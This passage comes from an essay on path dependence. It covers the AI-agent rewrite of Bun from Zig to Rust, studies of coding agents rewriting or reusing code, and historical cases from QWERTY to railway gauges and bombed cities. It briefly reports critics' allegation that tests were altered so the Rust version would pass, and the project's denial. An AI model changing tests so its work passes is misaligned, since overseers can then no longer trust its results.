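Sumner asked for a close translation that kept Bun's architecture, features and performance. He also kept the parts written in C and C++, including the engine that runs JavaScript. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to rewrite them too, and a mistake in the new tests could have hidden a mistake in the program.

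Sumner says barely anyone noticed when Claude Code switched. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had to search his own copy to confirm it, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. So Bun's team replaced most of the code but only modified the product. This matches the earlier argument about interdependent systems, which suggested that AI would often rebuild the inside of a system and keep its interface.

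The new version still broke some things that had worked in the old one. Sumner lists 19 known regressions of this kind and says the team has fixed them all. In one case, the Rust version crashed on a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, which the Zig code had ignored. In another, a line of code both checked a result and updated the server that developers use while building a website. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of released versions, so the update never happened in those. Spolsky warned that rewrites lose details like these, and a test suite that makes about a million checks did not catch them.

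Nineteen known problems is still few for half a million lines, about one for every 28,000, though others may not have been found yet. A close translation also copies old mistakes. The agents carried over an error in how Bun stores long file names, and they mistakenly set a storage limit of about 270,000 names instead of 8.4 million. Real projects reached the new limit, and the old error then crashed the program.

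### Would adapting Bun have been enough?

By Sumner's count in July, the Rust version fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. In one test, which built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. The team had tried to fix this memory leak in Zig but wasn't confident enough in the result to merge it.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), argues that other gains didn't need a rewrite. Sumner credits a speed increase of 2 to 5 per cent to an optimisation that works across programming languages, but Kelley replies that Zig has supported it for as long as Bun has existed. Kelley also says the work that made the program smaller had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner says the team was already testing Bun around the clock with random inputs before the rewrite, while Kelley says the team told him it did no such testing.

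The effect of Rust is also hard to isolate using the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). They report that Claude Code's typical processor use fell by more than half, but attribute this to changes in how Bun manages memory. The Linux version shrank from 88.5 to 77 megabytes, while the macOS versions grew slightly. Comparing the last Zig release with the first Rust release therefore measures several months of ordinary improvement as well as the rewrite.

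Kelley asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch errors in a million new lines when they missed so many in the old code. One answer is that the Rust compiler catches memory errors that the tests miss. But about 4 per cent of the Rust code is in blocks where the compiler relaxes its checks, and a compiler can't detect mistakes such as failing to ignore a leftover byte.

According to Techzine, critics said the project had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the project skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out altering them. He describes one test that failed for a harmless reason. The test checked that Bun would give an error when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the new version used less memory and read the file successfully.

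A participant in a forum discussion of Kelley's post, also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objected that the $165,000 hadn't bought a finished rewrite. They argued that an ordinary rewrite would have produced code that made proper use of Rust, and that Bun's team still has to pay for that work. Sumner also expects the team to keep restructuring the code. On this view, the 11-day change of language was the first step in a long modification of Bun.

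Bun also had non-technical reasons for leaving Zig. Willison reports that the Zig project bans AI-written contributions. Bun's team had made its own version of the Zig compiler and said it didn't plan to contribute the changes because of the ban. A Zig developer replied that the project had other reasons to refuse them. Kelley thinks the projects split mainly because their teams had different goals and had stopped getting along. When rewriting is easy, a firm can leave a supplier it is unhappy with instead of having to stay.

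### When a language stops being lock-in

On the day of the merge, Willison quoted Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp: "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so." Hashimoto thought Bun could move to almost any language in a week or two, and could discard Rust too when it stopped being useful.

Sumner chose Zig in 2021 and credits it with making Bun possible. If Rust would have been better in the long run, his choice was an example of second-degree path dependence, a sensible decision that later became hard to reverse. AI has made switching easier, so staying with the worse language would be an error the team could fix. Kelley wouldn't accept that Zig was the worse language.

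An owner doesn't need to be as sure of a choice she can undo. Willison describes a company that had agents rewrite its separate iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework that works on both. If the switch turned out to be a mistake, the company could have agents convert the apps back.

Suppose a rewrite costs 10 and is equally likely to bring a gain of 40 or a loss of 40. A firm that can't undo the rewrite loses 10 on average (20 − 20 − 10). If it can undo a bad rewrite for another 10 before the loss builds up, it gains 5 on average (20 − 5 − 10). This makes the rewrite worth trying, even though it is no more likely to turn out well. The earlier case for waiting relied partly on replacement being hard to undo, so it is weaker for software that can be restored this way.

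Owners can also abandon an attempt halfway. On 5 May, during the Bun rewrite, Sumner said there was a very high chance that the team would throw out all the code, according to heise's *AI Porting*. The team instead merged the code nine days later.

If rewriting software in another language takes little effort, programmers may do it for weak reasons. A long-time Rust programmer argues in *fast hard code* that AI makes the choice of language matter much less, so people base it more on marketing. Some rewrites may then follow fashion and barely improve the software.

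Not every project can move as easily as Bun did. Gergely says a team needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Many old programs have neither such an engineer nor such tests.

Even in Bun's case, only the language inside the program became easy to change. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, without requiring users to change their code. According to its release notes, Bun passed 1,450 of Node's test files at version 1.2 and 3,743 at version 1.4. As Bun copies Node's behaviour more closely, its users will rely more on that behaviour, which will make it harder to change. Bun can't stop supporting JavaScript without losing its users, though Hashimoto may be right that it can discard Rust.

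Easy rewriting may also create a new dependence. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI takes over software production, control over the means of producing it becomes more important. Gergely reports that Fable, the model Sumner had used, was temporarily unavailable because of American export controls. A firm that can change its code only with one company's model has replaced its old lock-in with dependence on that company. But Sumner says that anyone who understands the old Zig code can understand the translation, so his team could presumably still maintain it by hand.

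### When agents start again

An owner may want new code for legal reasons. A copyleft licence lets anyone reuse a program but requires them to publish whatever they derive from it on the same terms. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a library that detects a text file's character encoding, released a new version under a more permissive licence. He said the copyleft licence that had covered chardet for twenty years no longer applied because an AI agent had rewritten the library from scratch, but the original author disagreed.

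Prompted by the dispute, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had agents produce 69 rewrites of six copyleft Python projects for *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. The agents could read the original code, and nobody edited their work. In 15 runs, five models each rewrote one project under three sets of instructions, which ranged from a line-by-line rewrite to a new architecture. In the other 54, three models each rewrote all six projects from the ground up three times.

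All 15 runs in the first group passed a fixed set of tests, 14 of them only after the agents repaired their work. In the second group, 46 of 54 runs passed. The first draft in that group took a median of 30 minutes, and the repairs took another 20.

The tests were much weaker than Bun's. They ran only 20 to 58 per cent of the lines in the original programs, so an agent could have dropped much of the code and still passed. One rewrite had 1,673 lines where the original had 5,787. The agent may have simplified the code, or it may have left out functions that nobody tested.

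The agents' rewrites varied a lot in how closely they resembled the originals, even when the task was the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the program algo three times under the same instructions, and the results were 48, 2 and 39 per cent similar to the original on a standard measure of copied code. Across the 54 runs, the choice of model accounted for 0.1 per cent of the variation in similarity, while differences between repeated runs of the same task with the same model accounted for 61 per cent. Models with a settled tendency to keep or discard old code would probably produce more consistent results. Some of the variation arose because some agents did not delete old files.

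The rewrites also kept, on average, 54 per cent of the outside libraries that the originals relied on. One of the researchers then wrote each program from a description, without copying the original, and those versions also used 54 per cent of the original libraries. Moumoula and colleagues point out that anyone who writes a face-swapping program will use the same image-processing libraries. A programmer who starts from scratch therefore tends to choose the same libraries as everyone else, so rebuilding a program can leave those libraries as entrenched as before.

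### When agents add to existing code

Most programming extends software that already works. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) created a test called RepoReuse to see whether agents build on the code they find, described in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* The test has 75 chains of tasks in five established Python libraries. In each chain, an agent is asked to write new functions over five successive turns, and its code from one turn stays in place for the next. Each turn starts a new session, so the agent doesn't remember writing the earlier code, but its instructions list the functions it wrote and encourage it to reuse them.

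Ma and colleagues tested four models, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each with two sets of tools, for a total of 3,000 turns across the eight combinations. Each turn had a reference solution that called certain existing functions, and they checked whether the agent read those functions and whether it called them. They counted a function as duplicated if the agent didn't call it but called at least 80 per cent of the other functions on which that function relied.

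| Average over the eight combinations | At first | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions it used | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions it used (from turn 2) | 83.9% | 69.1% |
| Chains containing duplicated logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that agents increasingly reimplement code they already have while still passing their tests. The last row is weaker evidence of an increase than it looks, because a chain counts as duplicated from its first duplicate onwards, so the figure cannot fall. If every turn carried the same 13.8 per cent risk of duplication, about 52 per cent of chains would contain a duplicate by turn five (1 − 0.862⁵ ≈ 0.52), which is close to the result. The agents may therefore have been duplicating code at a steady rate. Duplicates would still build up, and somebody would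 have to fix each bug in the duplicated code in two places.

By the final turn, the agents usually hadn't looked at the library's code, but this neglect only slightly reduced their reuse of its functions, perhaps because they copied calls from their own earlier code. This doesn't show that they preferred to rebuild, since a considered preference would mean weighing an existing function against a new one and choosing the new one for a reason.

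The agents wrote new code even though they knew they had already written relevant functions. In every combination, they read at least 98.9 per cent of those functions but used fewer of them as the turns went on. Reading a single line was enough to count, so they may not have studied the functions closely.

Changing the instructions greatly affected how much earlier code the agent reused. In a further experiment with Qwen3.7-plus, the agent reused 30 per cent of its own functions when the instructions omitted them, 68 per cent when the instructions listed what each function did, and 29 per cent when they contained the full source code. The version with the list also included encouragement to reuse the functions, while the version with the source code didn't, so either the format or the encouragement could have caused the change. Either way, the agent presumably had no firm preference for new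 code, since different instructions more than doubled its reuse.

The duplicates also didn't replace the old functions, which stayed in use, so the agents were building alongside existing code without planning to. RepoReuse had no reviewer looking for duplicates. In Bun's rewrite, by contrast, reviewers compared each new file with the old one, and the agents kept to the original design.

Models that solved more of the tasks generally reused more code. With the better of its two toolsets, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash passed every test in 72 per cent of turns and used 76 per cent of the relevant library functions. With the same tools, Qwen3.7-plus passed every test in 30 per cent of turns and used 51 per cent of the functions. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't support the idea that better coding agents rebuild more.

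### Old code that becomes easier to keep

Banks and governments still depend on programs written in COBOL, a language from around 1960. Few programmers can read it now, which makes the programs expensive to maintain and risky to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted their models for modernising these programs, though both have a commercial interest in doing so.

AI that can translate COBOL can also explain it, and an owner who understands an old program has less reason to replace it. In the earlier cost comparison, with cheap construction and a return of 5 per cent elsewhere, replacing a system cost 160 and adapting it cost 242. Most of the 242 came from running the old system, at 12 a year. If an AI that could read the code cut this to 7 a year, adapting would cost 2 + 7 ÷ 0.05 = 142, and the owner would keep the old system.

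The Bun rewrite relied on the same ability. Before translating the code, the agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which the Zig code didn't record in one place. Sumner used the results to write Rust, but a team that wanted to stay with Zig could have used them to find memory errors in the existing code. Both approaches start with reading the old code, which AI made much easier.

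A COBOL program may also lack tests as good as Bun's. Comparing the old and new versions on the same transactions would help, but the program's owner would have to decide which differences were errors. If she needs AI to write years' worth of missing tests before she will risk replacing the program, she could instead use those tests to maintain the old one safely.

### Why factories are different

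Software is unusually easy to replace because its owner can copy it. Sumner's agents worked on four copies of Bun while the old version stayed in service. A power company can't copy a power station to experiment on, and rebuilding a production line means downtime.

Testing the rewrite was also quick, and crashes did little harm. Bun's tests start thousands of processes and write gigabytes of data, and they crashed the machine several times, but Sumner could restart it and carry on. Within hours, each round of tests gave the agents something to correct, whereas GM's managers needed months to discover how slowly their new factories would run.

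Replacing a factory is also harder to undo than replacing software. A user who dislikes the Rust version of Bun can reinstall the last Zig version, but GM couldn't put back the neighbourhood it had demolished at Hamtramck. Even in software, going back gets harder with time. Bun's team has added features to the Rust version that the Zig version never had, so returning to Zig would now mean translating those features. And a bank that restores its old program can't take back the payments that the new one has already sent.

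## When old networks and standards outlasted their reasons

Bun's owner could copy the program and test a replacement while the original kept running. Nobody can do that with a keyboard layout, a town or a railway gauge, because many separate people use it and each depends on what the others do. Historians and economists have studied how long such things last after the original reason for them is gone. Some lasted well over a thousand years, but in one case thousands of miles of railway changed gauge in two days.

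### The keyboard

In 1867 the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes and his partners applied for a patent on a typewriter. Its typebars tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession. According to David, Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. They moved the R into the top row so that a salesman could impress customers by pecking out TYPE WRITER using only that row.

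At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival machines had no typebars, so they had no jams to avoid. Several used the Ideal layout, whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. But touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s, was designed around Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

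David went further and claimed that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He pointed to a layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. If that were true, employers would have been passing up an unusually quick return for decades.

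*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviews the typing experiments and finds virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. The Navy study is weak because its two groups of typists weren't comparable and their progress was measured differently. It compared the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but the QWERTY group's average over the first four days with its average over the last four. Averaging made the QWERTY group's progress look smaller, since the typists were already improving during those first four days.

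A US government experiment in 1956 found no advantage to Dvorak's keyboard. Ten typists needed about 100 hours of training on it to get back to their old speed. With further practice, they improved less than typists who practised on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused the man who ran the experiment of bias, so it doesn't settle which keyboard is better either.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends heavily on how much faster the new layout is. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours, or 12.5 working days, and the new layout is 5 per cent faster. The typist needs 12.5 ÷ 0.05 = 250 working days, about a year, to make up the lost time. If the layout is 40 per cent faster, as an Apple advertisement quoted by David suggested it could be, she needs about 31 working days, or six weeks. An employer might refuse to pay for retraining that takes a year to recoup, even if the typist would gain over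 her career, because she could take the skill to another firm.

The dispute is about two separate claims: that the past influences the future, and that it locks people into choices that are no longer appropriate. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts the first and objects only to the second, stronger claim. Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) used probability theory and simple search experiments to examine QWERTY's origins, and found strong support for David's view that particular historical circumstances shaped the layout. This is compatible with Liebowitz and Margolis's finding, since an accidental layout can still be about as good as its rivals.

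The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also tested the stronger claim in 2009, running experimental markets to see whether participants would stay with an inferior product. They found no case in which participants did, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), and concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But a laboratory market has little history, and nobody in it has spent years learning a skill, so the result is better evidence about coordination than about the difficulty of retraining.

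The keyboard is therefore good evidence that early events can lock in a standard, but not that people will keep a very inefficient one. To test the second claim, it helps to look at cases where researchers could compare many places instead of one.

### Towns that outlived their rapids

On rivers in the American South-East, the last rapids before the sea usually lie on the fall line, where hard rock meets the coastal plain. Before railways, traders had to stop there and carry their goods past the rapids (a portage). Inland farmers brought tobacco down the James River in small boats and transferred it to ocean-going ships at the falls. The market there grew into Richmond, Virginia.

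Canals and railways made this advantage obsolete in the nineteenth century. *Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) asked whether the towns then shrank. The average fall-line county's share of the water-transport jobs on its river fell from 13.1 per cent in 1880 to 2.6 per cent in 1930. If only the rapids had kept people there, the towns should have declined as the jobs went.

Bleakley and Lin studied 53 river basins, comparing areas within 15 miles of where the river crosses the fall line with other areas in the same basin. They counted every crossing as a possible portage, even if they found no record of trade there. Towns that failed early may have left no records, so a sample of famous portages would have consisted mostly of survivors.

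The areas near crossings are still much more crowded. Bleakley and Lin describe the difference as 50 to 110 per cent, but these figures are differences in logarithms, which approximate percentages only when they are small. Converted exactly, their estimates mean that these areas had about three times the population density of others in 2000 (e^1.11 ≈ 3.0) and were about 1.7 times as bright in satellite photographs taken at night (e^0.50 ≈ 1.7).

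Two further comparisons suggest that trade was the cause. Portages with more land upstream, and so more farmers needing a market, are larger today. A 10 per cent larger area goes with about 4 per cent higher population density. The Mississippi's flow is so great at the fall line that no rapids form, and there is no city there. Bleakley and Lin also tested places further inland on the same rivers and found no clear effect.

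Bleakley and Lin think the portage towns lasted because people and firms want to be near one another and need some way of agreeing where. After the railway came, coal from inland Virginia went straight through Richmond to the coast, but tobacco still stopped there because the buyers and processors were already in the city. Old buildings can't explain much of the towns' persistence, since only a small fraction of today's housing dates from before the portages became obsolete, and that fraction is smaller in the portage towns than elsewhere.

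Bleakley and Lin's main difficulty is that they can't rule out that some large old investment they didn't measure explains the pattern. They checked housing, transport, social ties and other factors, and found no sign that any of them explained it. They also didn't show that anyone was worse off because the cities stayed where they were. The land along these rivers is fairly flat and similar, so a city 30 miles downstream might have been no better. If so, the portage towns are a case of first-degree path dependence, in which history determined the location but did no harm.

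### Cities after bombing

Unlike the portage towns, which kept their buildings after losing their natural advantage, Japanese cities bombed in the last months of the Second World War lost buildings but remained in good locations. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) followed 303 Japanese cities. American bombers targeted 66 cities and destroyed about half the built-up area in the median one. Around 80 per cent of the cities in the sample were virtually untouched, some because they were out of range, and these serve as a comparison.

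If cities simply grew from whatever size they were, the bombed cities should have stayed permanently smaller relative to the others. Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to estimate how much of each city's wartime population change was caused by bombing. They then tested whether growth after 1947 reversed it. The coefficient would be 0 if none of the loss was reversed and −1 if all of it was.

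They found −1.05 by 1960, a complete recovery. After adjusting for each city's prewar growth rate, they found −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. By either estimate, the typical city was back to its old relative size within about 20 years. Government reconstruction money explained very little of this. In the four worst-hit cities, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when their populations grew by 55 to 96 per cent.

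Davis and Weinstein conclude that harbours, plains and rivers largely determine where cities are. Their evidence includes much earlier periods, because Japan began counting its population long before it had industry. They ranked 39 Japanese regions by population density in 725 and in 1998, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

An obvious objection is that refugees simply went home. On average, only about 1 per cent of residents in bombed cities died, so most of the wartime fall in population came from people leaving. Davis and Weinstein reply that the atomic bombs killed more than 20 per cent of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, and that both cities returned to their earlier growth trends even though other Japanese discriminated against survivors. Their answer is reasonable, but it rests on two cities.

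After the bombing, people still owned their plots, and everyone knew where Hiroshima was and could expect others to return to it. We'd therefore expect the city to recover on the same site whether geography or shared expectations determine where cities are. To tell these explanations apart, we'd need a case in which the expectations disappeared too.

### Roman towns in Britain and France

*Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2014), a draft of an article published in 2018, compares Roman Britain with Roman France. The Romans had built similar towns in both. After the last legions left Britain around 410, its towns emptied, and none functioned as a town between about 450 and 600. In France, many towns survived under the Franks.

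When towns returned to Britain, people often built them away from the old Roman sites. Michaels and Rauch divided the land into one-kilometre squares and measured how much more likely a later town was to appear near a Roman site than away from one. From the early Middle Ages until about 1700, that ratio was roughly three times as high in France as in Britain. Today, 16 of the 20 largest French cities are near Roman towns, compared with 3 of the 20 largest British ones.

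The Romans placed many towns along roads their army used. By the Middle Ages the roads had deteriorated and water transport had improved, so access to the sea mattered more. In Britain, medieval towns were about two and a half times as likely as Roman towns to be on the coast or on a navigable river leading to it. In France, the share of towns with such access hardly changed, although many towns without it were less than 25 kilometres from a site that had it.

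This appears to have limited urban growth. In both countries, towns that had access to the sea in 1200 grew almost 10 per cent faster per century over the next 600 years, enough to make them about 1.7 times as large as inland towns that had started at the same size. Michaels and Rauch calculate that if all of France's larger towns had had such access in 1200, their total population in 1800 would have been 23 to 29 per cent higher. If only those with a suitable site within 25 kilometres had gained access, the increase would have been 10 to 12 per cent.

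These estimates probably overstate what France lost. A thriving port draws some of its people from other towns, so moving every town to the water wouldn't have given each of them the full advantage. Coastal towns may also have grown faster for reasons other than transport. Michaels and Rauch had a stronger reply to the suggestion that Britain's towns had always been less stable. Towns stayed put about as often in Britain as in France before the Romans, and again after the Middle Ages.

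Between 1200 and 1800, the French began work on canals to make up for their towns' bad locations. These canals now extend for more than 1,880 kilometres, and inland towns that eventually got one grew faster. The French modified the old network of towns by building waterways to them, at great expense, instead of moving the towns.

Britain went without functioning towns for about 150 years before it got its better network, and the benefits built up over many centuries. No planner who cared about the people living there would have chosen this. Michaels and Rauch note that the collapse wiped out property rights, the role of existing towns as obvious meeting points, and any chance of a national effort to rebuild. None of that happened in Japan, which may be why its cities came back where they had been and Britain's often didn't.

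### Railways that changed in two days

For decades, most railways in the American South ran on track 5 feet wide, while most of the rest of the country used 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the networks met, workers had to move the freight to another train or lift each wagon and change its wheels.

On 31 May and 1 June 1886, Southern railroads converted about 13,000 miles of track. They had agreed on the plan months earlier. Crews had already driven many of the spikes for the new rail position, and workshops had prepared wheels to fit. The crews then moved one rail three inches inwards and spiked it down. The companies adopted the Pennsylvania Railroad's width of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough for standard trains to use. They could correct the remaining half-inch difference later, during ordinary maintenance.

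Like the 31 users of technology A, the Southern companies each had little to gain from changing before their neighbours. But they belonged to a cartel that set freight rates and could organise a joint move. Daniel Gross (2020) argues in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that the cartel made the conversion easier. He compared freight records for individual routes and found that railways took a large share of the traffic from steamships, while total shipments and prices didn't change. The cartel therefore seems to have kept the savings from customers.

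The two days were only the end of a longer process. The Illinois Central had converted its Southern lines in 1881 and the Mobile and Ohio followed in 1885, which gave their competitors a reason to convert too. The job was also unusually easy, because the companies owned both the track and the trains, and they were making the track narrower. Widening it might have required longer sleepers, and wider trains might not have fitted through their tunnels.

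Spain built a high-speed network alongside its older railway, which has a wider gauge than France's. The high-speed lines, the first of which opened in 1992, mostly use standard gauge, while most of the older network keeps the wide gauge. Some trains can adjust their wheels to run on both. Spain gets fast connections to France without having to close its existing railway, but it has to maintain two networks.

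### Boston after the fire

In November 1872 a fire destroyed nearly 800 buildings in central Boston. Hornbeck and Keniston (2017), in *Creative Destruction*, used property records to compare how burned and unburned plots fared. By 1882, according to a summary by the American Economic Association (2017), buildings in the burned area were worth 67 per cent more than they would have been without the fire. Land values rose both in the burned area and on unburned plots nearby, and the gain was comparable to the value of the buildings before they burned.

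Owners had been free to rebuild before the fire, but Hornbeck and Keniston argue that they had too little incentive, because a better building also makes the plots around it more valuable and its owner doesn't collect that part of the gain.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five neighbours each own an old building worth 30. A new building costs 100 and is worth 110, plus 10 for each neighbour who also has one. An owner who rebuilds alone makes 110 − 100 = 10 but loses a building worth 30, so she keeps the old one. If all five rebuild, each new building is worth 150, so each owner makes 150 − 100 = 50, which is 20 more than the old building was worth.

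After a fire, an owner has no old building to give up, so she gains 10 by rebuilding even if nobody else does. Each new building gives her neighbours more reason to rebuild, and all five owners end up with 50. They could also have reached 50 without a fire by signing an agreement to rebuild.

The Boston result is a limited guide to clearing old systems elsewhere. The gain in land values roughly offset the value of the lost buildings, but the fire also destroyed the goods stored in them. Boston had also been growing rapidly, so there were tenants for better buildings. In a declining city, many of the plots might have stayed empty.

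The fire didn't erase the boundaries between plots, either, because people still owned the land on each side of them. With the buildings gone, there could hardly have been a cheaper time to change the street plan. The city wanted more land for wider streets, but the American Economic Association reports that landowners mostly refused.

### Four causes of persistence

These cases suggest four causes that keep an old system in place: natural advantage, coordination among users, durable structures and ownership. None of the studies concerns AI, so both this grouping and its implications for AI are inferences. It helps to compare what each event removed with what it left.

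| Event | What it removed | What it left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways bypass the portages | Natural advantage | Buildings, ownership, established markets | Towns stayed |
| Bombing of Japan | About half the buildings in a typical target | Natural advantage, ownership, expectations | Cities recovered in place |
| Boston fire | Buildings | Location, ownership | Better buildings, mostly on the old streets |
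| Collapse of Roman Britain | Working towns, ownership, expectations | Coasts and rivers | Many towns moved |
| Southern gauge agreement | The coordination problem | Track, trains, ownership | Gauge changed in two days |

The events differ in many other ways, so the table can't prove which cause mattered most. But Boston and the Japanese cities stayed where they were after their buildings were destroyed, which is evidence against the idea that cities stay put mainly because of their existing buildings.

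Durable structures are probably the constraint that AI would weaken most, since cheap robot labour would make them cheaper to replace. But Japan rebuilt half of many cities within two decades and kept them in the same places, so an AI that made construction ten times cheaper might also give us new buildings on old sites, connected to the same roads and pipes.

**Natural advantage** is harder to weaken directly, because planning can't move a harbour. Technology can change what a harbour is worth, as railways did with the rapids, and AI might speed this up. A factory staffed by robots doesn't have to be near houses or schools, so a site whose only advantage is cheap power might become attractive. But the portage towns lasted long after their advantage had gone, and cheaper engineering can also help people stay where they are. If AI had been able to dig canals for a tenth of the price, France's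 inland towns would have had even less reason to move.

Better planning should help most with **coordination among users**. A capable AI could do much of the work of 1886 well, such as finding a track width that suited everyone and scheduling thousands of crews. It could also find the five owners in the Boston example and draft an agreement that left each better off. Somebody would still have to make the agreement binding, as the cartel could for the railways.

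However, some systems that coordination keeps in place are ones nobody has reason to change. If a site downstream of Richmond would be no better, an AI able to move the whole city at once would gain nothing by moving it. The same is true of the keyboard if Liebowitz and Margolis are right. The French towns are different because they had better sites available, often close by. An AI would make the most difference where a bad choice has lasted only because nobody could organise a move, but we don't know how common such cases are. Liebowitz and Margolis think they are rare, while Michaels and Rauch's evidence suggests that at least one lasted for centuries.

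**Ownership** depends least on intelligence. Suppose widening a street requires land from 20 owners, and each is independently 95 per cent likely to accept a fair offer. The chance that all 20 accept is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If an AI tailored the offers so well that each owner was 99 per cent likely to accept, the chance would rise to about 82 per cent, which might be enough to get many stalled projects built.

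But owners could have AI advisers too. An owner whose adviser works out that the whole street depends on her plot might refuse a fair offer and hold out for most of the gain. If several owners did this, their demands could total more than the street was worth. The planner could then build a narrower street, choose another route or ask the government to take the land by law. A smarter planner might find a better route, but it would have no more right to the land than Boston had in 1872.

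## Whether an AI would favour what already exists

Boston kept its old street plan because the landowners refused to sell. An AI that could persuade every owner to sell would still need a reason to change the streets, and it might have a reason to leave them alone. People who prefer to keep what exists do so for several reasons, and an AI could share only some of them.

### Four grounds for keeping things

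Suppose an architect offers to replace a town's library with a better one on the same site, and four councillors vote against it for different reasons. The first has a status quo bias, and would have voted for the architect's design if it had been the building already standing. The second objects to the switching cost, including two years without a library. The third is uncertain whether the new building will work as well as the drawings suggest. The fourth values the old library for itself, and would keep it even if a better one could replace it.

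All four cast the same vote, but different facts would change their minds.

| Ground | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Status quo bias | Comparing the two libraries without knowing which one exists |
| Switching cost | A free and instant exchange |
| Uncertainty | Reliable evidence of how the new library would work |
| Valuing the old library for itself | None of these, though a large enough benefit could outweigh it |

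### Experiments on people

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser ran the standard experiments on status quo bias, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave people different versions of the same choice. In one, the participant has job offers from two colleges. College A, on the east coast, has more prestige, while College B, on the west coast, offers a better chance of a permanent post. In others, the participant already works at one of the colleges and has an offer from the other.

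*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) lists the original effect sizes for three of these scenarios. In percentage terms, making an option the status quo was about equivalent to raising its share from 50 per cent to 98 per cent for the jobs, 85 per cent for a road safety budget and 69 per cent for an investment. The investment result could have been due to chance.

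Pilli and Nallur also repeated the scenarios with 1,100 people, who made their choices in conversation with a chatbot. These are the results for people who had only simple questions to answer beforehand:

| Option | Share choosing it when it was the status quo | When neither was | When the alternative was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 60% of the safety budget on cars | 51% | 23% | 14% |
| Moderate-risk investment | 74% | 73% | 22% |
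| College A | 70% | 55% | 53% |

Pilli and Nallur say the investment scenario had no status quo effect, but their own counts suggest it had the largest one. Their effect size compares the 74 per cent who kept the moderate-risk investment with the 78 per cent who kept the high-risk one. Both figures would be high and similar if people simply kept whatever they had.

A preference for the status quo in these experiments isn't always a bias. Someone who already works at College A would have to move across the country to take the other job. An official who finds a 60/40 budget in place might reasonably suppose that her predecessors had a reason for it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser accepted that switching cost and uncertainty could explain some of the pattern. They also suggested psychological causes such as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In their investment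 scenario, they removed most of the switching cost by telling people that the taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant, and the original effect was weakest there.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect status quo bias. Their example is someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good. If she thinks lowering it would be harmful too, she has to explain why the present average happens to be about the best one. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

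Switching costs can justify keeping a system as it is, because they may make a change in either direction a net loss. Suppose the best setting for a system is 50, and any other setting loses the square of its distance from 50, so the present setting of 48 loses 4. If the switching cost is 9, the owner should keep any setting between 47 and 53, including 48. If AI cut the switching cost to 1, she should keep only settings between 49 and 51, and so should move from 48 to 50. Lower switching costs therefore make the status quo harder to defend on these grounds.

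Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test removes the switching cost from the comparison. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and nobody can remove it for years. To offset the loss, doctors use a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Later the chemical disappears, and as its effect wears off, people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Someone who thinks the doctors should not reverse the treatment to prevent this seems to accept that higher intelligence would be better, since keeping it now requires no intervention. Bostrom and Ord conclude that such a person has a strong reason to support raising intelligence even if there had never been a chemical.

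The double reversal test can expose a bias about which state is better, but anyone considering an expensive change would still have to compare the gain with the cost of switching. A railway company might welcome a better gauge if it came free and still be right not to pay for the conversion.

### Cohen's case for existing things

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the fourth councillor's position in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). Cohen was a socialist and wasn't defending existing inequalities. He argued that if something is valuable, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, not merely to maintain the total amount of value in the world. On this view, someone who would destroy a good statue to make a slightly better one from the same stone fails to value the statue properly.

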